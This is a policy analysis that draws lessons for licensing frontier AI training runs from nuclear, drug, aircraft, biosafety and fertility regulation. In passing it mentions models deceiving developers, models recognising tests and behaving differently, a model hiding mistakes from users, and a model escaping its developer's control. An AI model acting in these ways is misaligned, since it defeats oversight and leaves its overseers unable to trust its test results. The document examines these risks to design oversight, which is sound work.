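Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier training, like nuclear power, depends on large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that an international group of exporting countries controls, whereas only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. These similarities help a regulator find the projects it has to license, but not judge whether they are safe.

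Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to estimate how often many types of accident will begin. Under draft NRC guidance, these estimates determine how carefully a company must analyse each type. The strictest methods apply to events expected at least once in 10,000 years of operation, and companies can usually ignore those expected less than once in a million. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a new model will deceive its developer. New reactor designs also lack a long operating record, which makes them closer to AI, but the physical laws that govern them are known.

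Reactor designs also change slowly. The NRC can spend 18 months reviewing a design that may run for decades, and a company that builds the same design again can expect a quicker review. An AI developer might replace its best model within months. Approval of the old model would provide little information about the new one, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

The most important difference is that a model, unlike a power plant, can be copied. If the NRC orders a reactor shut down, the chain reaction stops, and the remaining fuel and waste stay on a site that inspectors can visit. If thieves copy a model's weights before a licensing body suspends the training run, they can keep using the model on their own chips. A training licence therefore has to put more of its protections, particularly security checks, before the first hold point than a reactor licence does.

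## What do drug and aircraft approvals show about expert panels and delegated testing?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes it fairly easy for a company to start testing a new medicine on people and much harder to sell it. Its staff decide whether a medicine can go on sale, sometimes after asking a committee of outside experts for advice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the safety findings, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

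### Two gates for a new medicine

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin 30 days later if an ethics board has approved it and the FDA has not objected. The FDA can also object after the trial has started. In either case, the objection, called a clinical hold, stops the trial until the company has dealt with the problem.

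A drug company first runs small trials to check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and then larger trials of safety and effectiveness in patients. It submits the results to the FDA and cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date.

Companies could once sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. In 1937 a medicine containing a toxic antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that the law that followed made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more information. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA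 180 days to decide and required its approval before any sale.

A 30-day rule is reasonable for early drug trials because they involve few people, and doctors can stop the drug if someone becomes ill. A licensing body could adapt the rule for the first stage of a training run. In the earlier 87-day example, the developer might give 30 days' notice, train for nine days until the first hold point, and then need explicit approval to continue. That stage would use about three times the compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, so reviewers could compare the checkpoint with existing models of similar size. The developer would still need strong security from the first day.

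### How often the FDA follows its advisers

At the FDA, a team including doctors, statisticians and chemists reviews each application to sell a drug, usually in six to ten months. These scientists and their immediate supervisors, rather than political appointees, have nearly always made the decision, according to *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. The FDA can also refer an application to an advisory committee made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts. The members discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the vote does not bind the agency.

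Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted. Of these, 271 concerned new products, 78 new uses for existing ones and 27 safety measures, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was more restrictive than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided, but media coverage and committee members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

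A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), seems to show the opposite. It found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of advisory committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, but that when it disagreed about a new drug, it usually approved the drug against the committee's advice. Most of the difference between the studies comes from when the researchers counted.

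| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA disagreed one year later | FDA disagreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was more cautious than its advisers in 22 of the 30 disagreements (73%), close to the earlier result. By November 2022, it had approved most of the drugs it had held back. It had also approved more of the drugs the committees opposed, typically about two years after the vote. Companies may have produced better evidence by then, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at it. The one-year count is more useful for comparison with training runs, since a year's delay would often amount to a refusal.

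High agreement doesn't prove that the advice changed many decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may have persuaded the FDA or only predicted its decisions. The FDA may also have organised the meetings to favour the result it wanted. It writes the voting questions, and for some drugs it asked whether to delay approval until a trial finished, rather than whether the drug worked.

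The FDA can also choose not to consult an advisory committee. Committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers have questioned whether the agency has stable, transparent criteria for referring drugs to a committee. A body that licenses training runs could avoid unwelcome advice by not consulting a committee. The law could prevent this by requiring committee review of certain runs, such as any that the developer expects to produce a model more capable than those already licensed.

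#### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling its advisers is aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis suggested they would fail. The complete data later showed a small benefit at the higher dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members said no and the other was uncertain.

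The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, but the FDA had not asked the committee whether that was enough to justify approval. Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so he has personal experience of how the FDA treats its advisers.

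Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* says part of the outrage arose because such disagreements are rare. The vote did not stop the approval, but because it was public, everyone could see that the agency had relied on an argument its experts had not endorsed. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, then paid for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, so few people took it.

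The FDA granted Biogen's drug accelerated approval on the condition that the company run another trial to find out whether patients benefited. Biogen had until 2030 to finish, but in January 2024 it gave up the drug and ended the trial, leaving the question unanswered.

Promises to do research after approval are often hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 (31%) of their 85 commitments to further studies. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Licence conditions for a training run could go further by making each promised test due at a hold point. The developer would then have to finish the test to continue, whereas a drug company can keep selling while its study is late.

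### Committees and councils in 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in spring 2025, held fewer advisory committee meetings and limited drug company employees' role as committee members. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against its advisers after three of the seven (43%), approving two drugs they opposed and rejecting one they supported. The rate was 16% in the previous five years, but seven meetings are too few to show a trend.

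In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he saw no need for committee meetings on individual drugs. He preferred committees to discuss how the agency should evaluate treatments for a disease, such as which outcomes a trial should measure, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. For training runs, a committee could similarly agree on test methods before any developer applies, without holding up a run. But a general discussion would not have revealed that Biogen's two trials contradicted each other.

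The FDA's first drug advisory committee meeting in nine months took place in April 2026. The committee voted 6–3 against one cancer drug and 7–1 in favour of a new use for another. Restarting the meetings was harder than stopping them. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that in July the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, with two meetings due that month. The FDA began a nationwide search for new members on 30 September, according to the law firm Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). A committee on training runs might have only a few applications a year, so it would need regular work between them to keep its members and their experience.

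#### A council of senior officials

While the outside committees were meeting less often, Makary set up an internal council for selected drugs. Companies whose products matched national priorities could receive a voucher for a review lasting one to two months instead of six or more. Staff still reviewed the application, then presented it to the council one to two weeks before the target date. The council made a recommendation by majority vote.

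Under FDA's staff manual *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), the commissioner chairs the council but does not vote on whether a drug is ready for approval. The council's recommendation goes to the director of the FDA centre responsible for the drug, who can reject it but must give written reasons either way. However, the director is also a member of the council and can vote on the recommendation. Many of the other members report directly to the commissioner, according to the advocacy group CSPI (2026). The council is therefore less independent than an outside committee, and it does not meet in public.

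The FDA reported approving two cancer drugs in the programme 44 and 55 days after the companies filed their applications. Kesselheim argued that nobody could do the usual detailed review in that time. The Associated Press reported that officials had told staff they could skip certain regulatory steps for an obesity pill. But the FDA delayed its review of two other drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns.

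The choice of drugs also attracted criticism. CSPI found that 10 of the 22 drugs with vouchers came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This shows how officials could use faster review as a political reward, although it does not show that the FDA approved an unsafe drug. A licensing body for training runs would need published rules on whose application it reviews first.

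Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme and the council was dormant, although the FDA said work was continuing. Five of the programme's 12 approvals came after Makary left, and the council did not examine the latest two, so the staff could evidently complete a review without it. Sara Brenner, a former council member, returned as acting commissioner around the start of December, so the programme's future is uncertain.

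### Would drug-style approval suit a training run?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. The two reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly because it needs the regulator's permission, and it behaves well because it will need permission again for its next product. AI developers would have the same incentive because they release new models often.

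They identify six conditions that help this system work for medicines. Large training runs meet some of them much better than others.

The first is a clearly defined product. A drug is usually a particular molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is harder to define because developers can modify it or connect it to new tools, and a test of one version may reveal little about the next. A pretraining run is easier to identify, since it has a planned amount of compute and a known location. Carpenter and Ezell also see a reason to consider approval at this stage, because a model is worth stealing even if it never goes on sale, whereas a failed drug can be stored safely.

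The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. This is fairly easy for now because frontier training is so expensive. It would become harder if the companies using a model changed it in ways that mattered more than the original training.

Measuring risk is the biggest problem. Drug reviewers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. If a drug caused liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no cases in a trial of 3,000 patients, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. A tester could also give a model 3,000 tasks, but the results would be weak evidence about how it would behave in a situation unlike any of them. Models also sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently because of it, which a patient's liver cannot do.

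Carpenter and Ezell compare the search for dangerous behaviour in AI models to the stress tests that banks faced before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Such testing is useful, but it cannot give the probability of a disaster that nobody thought to test for.

The fourth condition is that the regulator can see whether testing takes place. Drug companies register their trials with the FDA, and outside hospitals and scientists take part in them. An AI developer can run its tests privately and leave out embarrassing results. A licence could require the developer to log every test of a checkpoint and give the regulator access to the logs, but the regulator would still not see tests run on an undeclared copy.

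Regulators also have to be able to detect unauthorised development. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely because doctors, pharmacies and insurers would notice. Data-centre reports like those Belfield proposes could reveal a large training run, but smaller runs and training in other countries would be easier to miss.

Finally, the drug industry has a manageable number of companies and strong supporting institutions. Doctors decide who should take an approved drug, and insurers decide whether to pay for it, as Medicare did with aducanumab. Frontier AI also has few companies, but most users have no equivalent of a prescribing doctor.

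Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and regulatory experience might overcome these obstacles. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, as the United States did with drugs. A 1906 law let officials remove products from sale, but Congress did not require evidence of safety before sale until after the 1937 poisonings. They recognise, however, that if the first serious AI accident were catastrophic, there might be no chance to learn from it.

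### How the FAA handles unfamiliar designs

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design. The FAA and the manufacturer first settle the certification basis, the list of safety rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the manufacturer applies, so the requirements do not keep changing while it builds the aircraft. *Certified Safe* borrows this idea, but an AI regulator would not have decades of existing rules to choose from.

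If the rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions that must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. A type certification board of FAA managers and specialists meets the manufacturer at several stages to identify such features and decide how to examine them.

The Boeing 787 shows that special conditions help only if someone identifies the right danger. The FAA wrote special conditions for the plane's lithium-ion batteries in 2007. Boeing estimated that a battery would release smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice, when the whole fleet had flown for about 52,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied about 0.005 cases by then. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside one battery cell, and that the FAA had missed this.

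### Delegation and the 737 MAX

For each rule in the certification basis, someone has to decide whether tests and calculations show that the aircraft complies. Federal law lets the FAA delegate many of these decisions. Since 2009, a unit inside Boeing has made them on the FAA's behalf, although its members remain Boeing employees.

Delegation is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the government does not have to employ them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

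The dangers became clear with the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's process because American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010, but that figure excludes deaths on foreign airlines flying FAA-certified aircraft.

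Investigators found that FAA engineers responsible for assessing MCAS did not know how Boeing had changed it, although some FAA flight-test staff did. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. An international team of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA's limited knowledge and involvement had left it unable to assess MCAS independently.

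A House of Representatives committee also found that several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about an important test result but did not tell the agency. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

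Pressure from managers probably made such silence more likely. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported undue pressure. But returning every finding to the FAA would not have solved the whole problem. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

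#### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed who controlled it:

- The FAA must approve each person who joins a manufacturer's delegated unit and assign advisers to support them.
- Supervisors who interfere with the unit's work can face fines.
- The FAA cannot delegate findings about critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them.
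- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command.

The law also set up an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety practices. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference. The reforms made the unit's staff safer, but managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs, so the conflict of interest remained.

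### What this means for AI evaluators

An outside evaluator under contract to an AI developer is more independent than a Boeing employee, because the developer does not set the salaries of the evaluator's staff and cannot dismiss them. But the developer can refuse to renew the contract or restrict access to the next model, and a small evaluator might depend heavily on that income and access. A licensing body could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator itself, even if the developer still pays.

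The body should also keep the most uncertain judgements for its own staff. In the earlier example, an evaluator could run the 500 cybersecurity tasks at each hold point, because the method and acceptable range would already be clear. The body's reviewers should examine the developer's claim that its safeguards can contain a model that scores up to 50%, and decide whether a new tool or training method makes the existing tests unsuitable. The most consequential mistake on the 737 MAX was an assumption about pilots that routine compliance tests might not have caught.

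An evaluator's finding should apply only to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. If the developer later gives the model more freedom to act, as Boeing did with MCAS, the developer should have to tell the evaluator and the licensing body at the same time and identify which findings may no longer hold. The evaluator should send its report to the developer and the licensing body simultaneously, so that the developer can't delay or soften a warning before the licensing body sees it.

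The licensing body would also need enough experts to repeat some of the evaluator's tests. If it rechecked a random 10% of an evaluator's findings, an evaluator that had made 10 misleading findings would have about a 65% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. That might discourage deliberate dishonesty, but it would not catch a mistake that the evaluator and the regulator both made, so reviewers would still need to question the method itself. A senior official who overruled the reviewers should have to record the reasons in writing.

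## How are hazardous experiments approved before they begin?

Some laboratory work is dangerous long before it leads to a product. A modified virus, for example, can escape from the laboratory, and nobody can recall it once it spreads. Officials who approve such experiments have to judge a plan, as they would for a training run. American officials have done this for genetic engineering since the 1970s, and in July 2026 they adopted a much stricter policy for dangerous pathogens. Britain's fertility regulator divides such decisions among several committees.

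### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, but they did not know how dangerous the altered organisms might be. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974. An early plan gave a third of the seats to non-scientists, such as ethicists and theologians, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014).

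The committee's first major task was to write guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. They built on a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists had sorted experiments by risk, matched precautions to each type and agreed that some should not be done yet. The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money for this research. Congress considered extending them to private companies but never did, although many companies followed them voluntarily.

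The amount of review depended on the experiment. Tulane University's *Recombinant DNA Categories* lists six categories from a later version of the guidelines. The strictest covered work such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug when the microbe was not known to acquire that trait naturally. Experiments in this category needed approval from the institution's biosafety committee, a review by the RAC and approval from the NIH director. Some other categories also involved NIH or the RAC, while lower-risk work needed only local oversight and the last category was exempt.

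#### Routine work moves to local committees

NIH began relaxing its rules for recombinant DNA research in 1978 after a long struggle, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by NIH director Fredrickson. About 80% of studies used one laboratory strain of bacteria, *E. coli* K-12. In 1980 NIH let many of the scientists using it notify only their local committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Representatives of the local committees then wrote to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which voted in July 1981 to exempt K-12 research.

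The RAC went on to review gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. A subcommittee drafted more than 100 questions for applicants in 1985, well before anyone applied. The RAC approved its first human study in 1988. The approval was delayed because the investigators did not want to hand over safety data they hoped to publish.

Applications for gene therapy trials multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were alike. Each went to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a local ethics board, a local biosafety committee and the FDA. In 1995 NIH agreed that the FDA would take the lead in reviewing them. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) then proposed closing the RAC and leaving approval to the FDA, which already had the legal power to give it. After public opposition, NIH kept the committee but ended its role in approving individual studies.

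The RAC continued to give advice in public. By the early 2010s, its members had 15 days to decide whether a study deserved a full discussion. Under the guidelines, three of the 21 members could trigger a discussion, although in practice NIH waited for five. The investigator then answered written questions, gave a short talk at one of the committee's quarterly meetings and received a letter with its findings. The share of studies that received a full discussion fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012.

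Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Later inquiries found conflicts of interest and poor reporting of serious side effects. Many investigators had been sending their reports to the FDA but not to NIH, so the two agencies built a shared database. NIH also had its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee review trials before local committees did, so that the local committees could use its advice.

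#### Why the committee closed

In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA argued that the extra review was no longer needed. *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* (Mezher, 2018) reports that they wanted to spare companies from doing the same work twice. NIH ended the requirement to submit gene therapy studies (NIH, 2019). A successor committee advises on new biotechnologies in general but does not review individual studies. *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020) objects that the United States had lost its highest level of review for genetic experiments with novel risks.

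NIH relaxed the rules for E. coli K-12 because of growing experience. The later cuts had more to do with workload and with the FDA, which was reviewing the same studies with stronger legal powers. A body that licenses training runs would probably not overlap with another regulator in this way, but it could easily receive just as many similar applications.

NIH plans to rely even more on local committees. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, not only modified DNA. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), each institution would need NIH to approve a written promise of compliance every four years and would have to publish its committee's membership. It would also have to report every incident in its two most secure types of laboratory.

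### Experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous

Scientists sometimes alter a pathogen to learn how it might become more infectious or resist a vaccine. This work could help prevent a pandemic, though it could also cause one by accident.

Under guidance from 2017, the agency funding an experiment decided whether to refer it to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services. The group advised the agency, which made the final decision. The group is known to have reviewed only three projects by early 2023. Critics thought this system too narrow because the group never saw projects that a funder had judged to be outside the definition of research that needed review. The funder also had a reason to judge leniently, since it had often already decided that the science was worth funding.

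A 2024 policy greatly increased the number of pathogens and experiments that needed review, according to COGR, an association of research universities. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a new approach and suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous.

#### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both earlier systems. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund an experiment that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If an experiment only "could potentially" do so, the government may fund it after a review.

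The scientist must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either group, and the scientist's institution certifies the answer. If the work might be dangerous, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist analyse the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the danger. The funding agency checks for cases that the scientist and institution missed.

Proposals that may be dangerous then go to a single national review board, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency still makes the decision. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors reported no concern. These audits partly solve the problem with the 2017 guidance, because the board no longer depends entirely on the funder to find cases. Even at the maximum rate, a proposal with a false statement would have a 75% chance of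 not being audited in a given year.

The institution's panel reviews approved work at least once a year. A scientist who finds that an experiment may now fall into the banned group must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The board, officially the "independent third-party review body", may be less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts. It also has no basis in statute, so a later president could abolish it. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that had reached the full US Senate by September 2025, would create a similar board by law.

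#### Early criticism and delay

Whether the policy bans work or allows it to be reviewed depends on a forecast, but the policy does not give a probability for either category. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage infectious disease research generally. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria.

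Vague rules have already delayed research. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects must wait until the new system is working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave 90 days to create the board and 120 to write guidance, making the deadlines 18 October and 17 November. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. A licensing body for training runs should be ready to accept applications before unlicensed training becomes illegal.

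### Britain's fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility clinics and embryo research in the United Kingdom. Its full membership sets policy, while committees decide individual cases. If a committee refuses a licence, the applicant can ask a separate appeals committee to reconsider, and can then appeal to the High Court on a point of law.

The UK Parliament, for example, legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 but required the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to approve each case. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe disease. To prevent children from inheriting them, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria.

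The HFEA approved mitochondrial donation in three stages. The full Authority first considered whether the technique was safe enough for anyone to use. HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2016) lists this for decision on 15 December. After advice from a panel of scientists, the Authority allowed cautious use. The HFEA explains that its Licence Committee then examined whether a particular clinic had the right staff, skills and equipment. Newcastle Fertility Centre passed in March 2017. Finally, the Statutory Approvals Committee considered each patient. It approved the first two nearly a year later, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*.

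The committee's decision is the last step, and by 31 October 2021 it had approved every application, according to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. This might mean the committee was too lenient, but the clinic also had good reason to apply only for patients who clearly qualified. By July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients, and eight babies had been born.

When the HFEA approved a woman for mitochondrial donation, it could tell little about how her treatment would turn out. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* describes a study of 32 approved women. Doctors collected eggs from 25 of them and were able to use the technique for 19, of whom seven had given birth and one was pregnant.

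The regulator also had trouble getting results published. In July 2023, the chair of its scientific advisory committee reminded the Newcastle team that they had promised to publish their research but apparently had not. Three outside experts who advise on individual patients were also invited to question the team (HFEA, 2023). The main papers appeared two years later.

The committees also report to the full Authority. In January 2026, the chair of the approvals committee described its workload and a review of which conditions should qualify for a type of embryo testing (HFEA minutes, 2026). Medical treatment had improved, so some earlier judgements about serious disease might be out of date. A body licensing frontier AI training runs would need to revise its policies in the same way, but much more often.

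### Which parts would suit training runs?

| | RAC before 1996 | US pathogen policy of 2026 | HFEA, mitochondrial donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cases arrive | Institutions submit them | Scientists or funders identify them; the board audits others | The clinic applies, then seeks approval for each patient |
| Expert review | Scientists and lay members | Institution's panel, then national board | Scientific panel on the technique; outside advisers on patients |
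| Final decision | NIH director | Funding agency | Full Authority on policy; committees on clinics and patients |

The HFEA's three questions would work well for AI. A licensing body's full membership could decide whether to allow a new training method, such as continuous training. A committee could then inspect the developer and its cluster, and a smaller group could examine each run. In the earlier 87-day example, a developer that had passed the first two steps would mainly have to defend its forecasts and its plan for hold points.

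The body could also exempt routine work, as the RAC did for one familiar strain of E. coli, K-12, but it would have to define "routine" narrowly. A larger model trained by a familiar method may still have new abilities, so an exemption should apply only to runs of about the same size and with the same tools as earlier ones.

Developers should not decide alone which runs need a full review. They could submit a short statement for every large run, including those they consider routine, and the licensing body could audit a sample. It could also borrow the RAC's rule that a few members can prompt a full discussion, so that a minority of reviewers could question a run even if most saw nothing unusual in it.

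NIH credits the RAC's openness with helping the public accept genetic engineering, although it was describing its own committee. Public discussion would be harder for AI training runs, because scientists usually want to publish their work eventually, whereas AI developers may want to keep a training method secret for as long as it gives them an advantage. The licensing body could debate general policies in public, such as which tools a model may use during training, and discuss a developer's methods and security in private.

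Local committees would be much less reliable inside AI companies than in universities. Even university committees asked the RAC to exempt most of the work they oversaw. An AI company's committee would be judging a project the whole business might depend on, while competitors trained their own models. It could prepare evidence and check small changes, but it should not approve a run on the licensing body's behalf.

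These systems are also slow by AI standards. The 87-day run could start and finish between two of the RAC's quarterly meetings, and the pathogen board's normal review could take longer than the run. Leaving the developer's chips idle for even the 30-day urgent review would cost about $288 million at the price assumed earlier. Most of the review would therefore have to happen while the developer was still using its chips for other work.

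The American systems also rely on the threat of withdrawing federal funding, which AI developers may not need. In 1980 NIH learned that an American scientist had tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel to avoid the RAC. NIH could punish him by cutting off his funding. A company that moved a training run abroad might have no federal grants to lose, so the licensing body would need some other leverage, such as control of the company's chip supply.

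## Should meeting defined criteria guarantee approval?

A licensing law can give its published criteria one of three legal effects. Under guaranteed approval, the licensing body must grant a licence to any developer that meets them. Under a residual refusal power, a run must meet all the criteria, but the body can still refuse a licence if it finds some other danger. Under open discretion, the law sets only a broad standard, such as the public interest, and officials decide what it requires in each case.

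No legislature is known to have decided whether meeting defined criteria should guarantee approval of a training run. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam reports that several proposals in the US Congress include mandatory evaluations or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had become law by late November 2026.

### Guaranteed approval

Developers commit money to chips and data centres long before they use them, so they value predictability. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company in that position can prepare for a test it knows about but not for a refusal on unannounced grounds.

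Fixed criteria also make it easier to treat companies equally. An official who is unsure about an application may trust a large company more than a newcomer with the same evidence, or may favour a company with political connections. If approval is guaranteed, a developer that meets the criteria does not need the official's goodwill and can go to court if it is refused a licence.

The main weakness of guaranteed approval is that the body must approve a run it believes is dangerous if the criteria do not cover the danger. New technology can easily create such gaps. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a much smaller version,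 o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Their example concerns which models a law should cover, but a licence criterion written before o1 could have become outdated just as quickly.

Developers may also game the criteria by training a model on questions like those in the test, or by choosing a way of counting compute that keeps a run just below a limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several points a law would have to settle, such as whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

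A licensing body can make its tests harder to game by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret. It can also revise the criteria when it discovers a new danger. However, someone has to notice the danger before anyone can write a test for it, and if meeting the criteria guaranteed approval, the body would have to keep approving runs that met the old criteria until the new test took effect.

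### A residual power to refuse

A residual power would let the body act during that delay. Suppose a developer meets every criterion, but reviewers learn that its new training method has made a smaller model hide mistakes from users. The body could refuse the larger run until the developer explains the result, even though no published test covers that behavior.

Officials could use the power so often that the criteria would hardly matter. A developer would spend months meeting them and then, in effect, face a second, unwritten test. The law could limit this risk by requiring officials to identify a specific danger, give their evidence and say what would change their minds.

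How much the power adds depends on how broadly the law defines danger. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft bill would allow this only for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control (Baker Botts, 2026, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*). Such a short list prevents many arbitrary decisions, but it would not cover a model whose main danger was helping someone build a nuclear weapon.

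### Open discretion

Under a public-interest standard, officials could consider questions that are hard to turn into a test for a single run, such as whether several developers are racing to train similar models, or whether the country can respond to the abilities a model is likely to have. They could also react quickly to a scientific surprise. Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator and wants the regulator to be able to respond flexibly.

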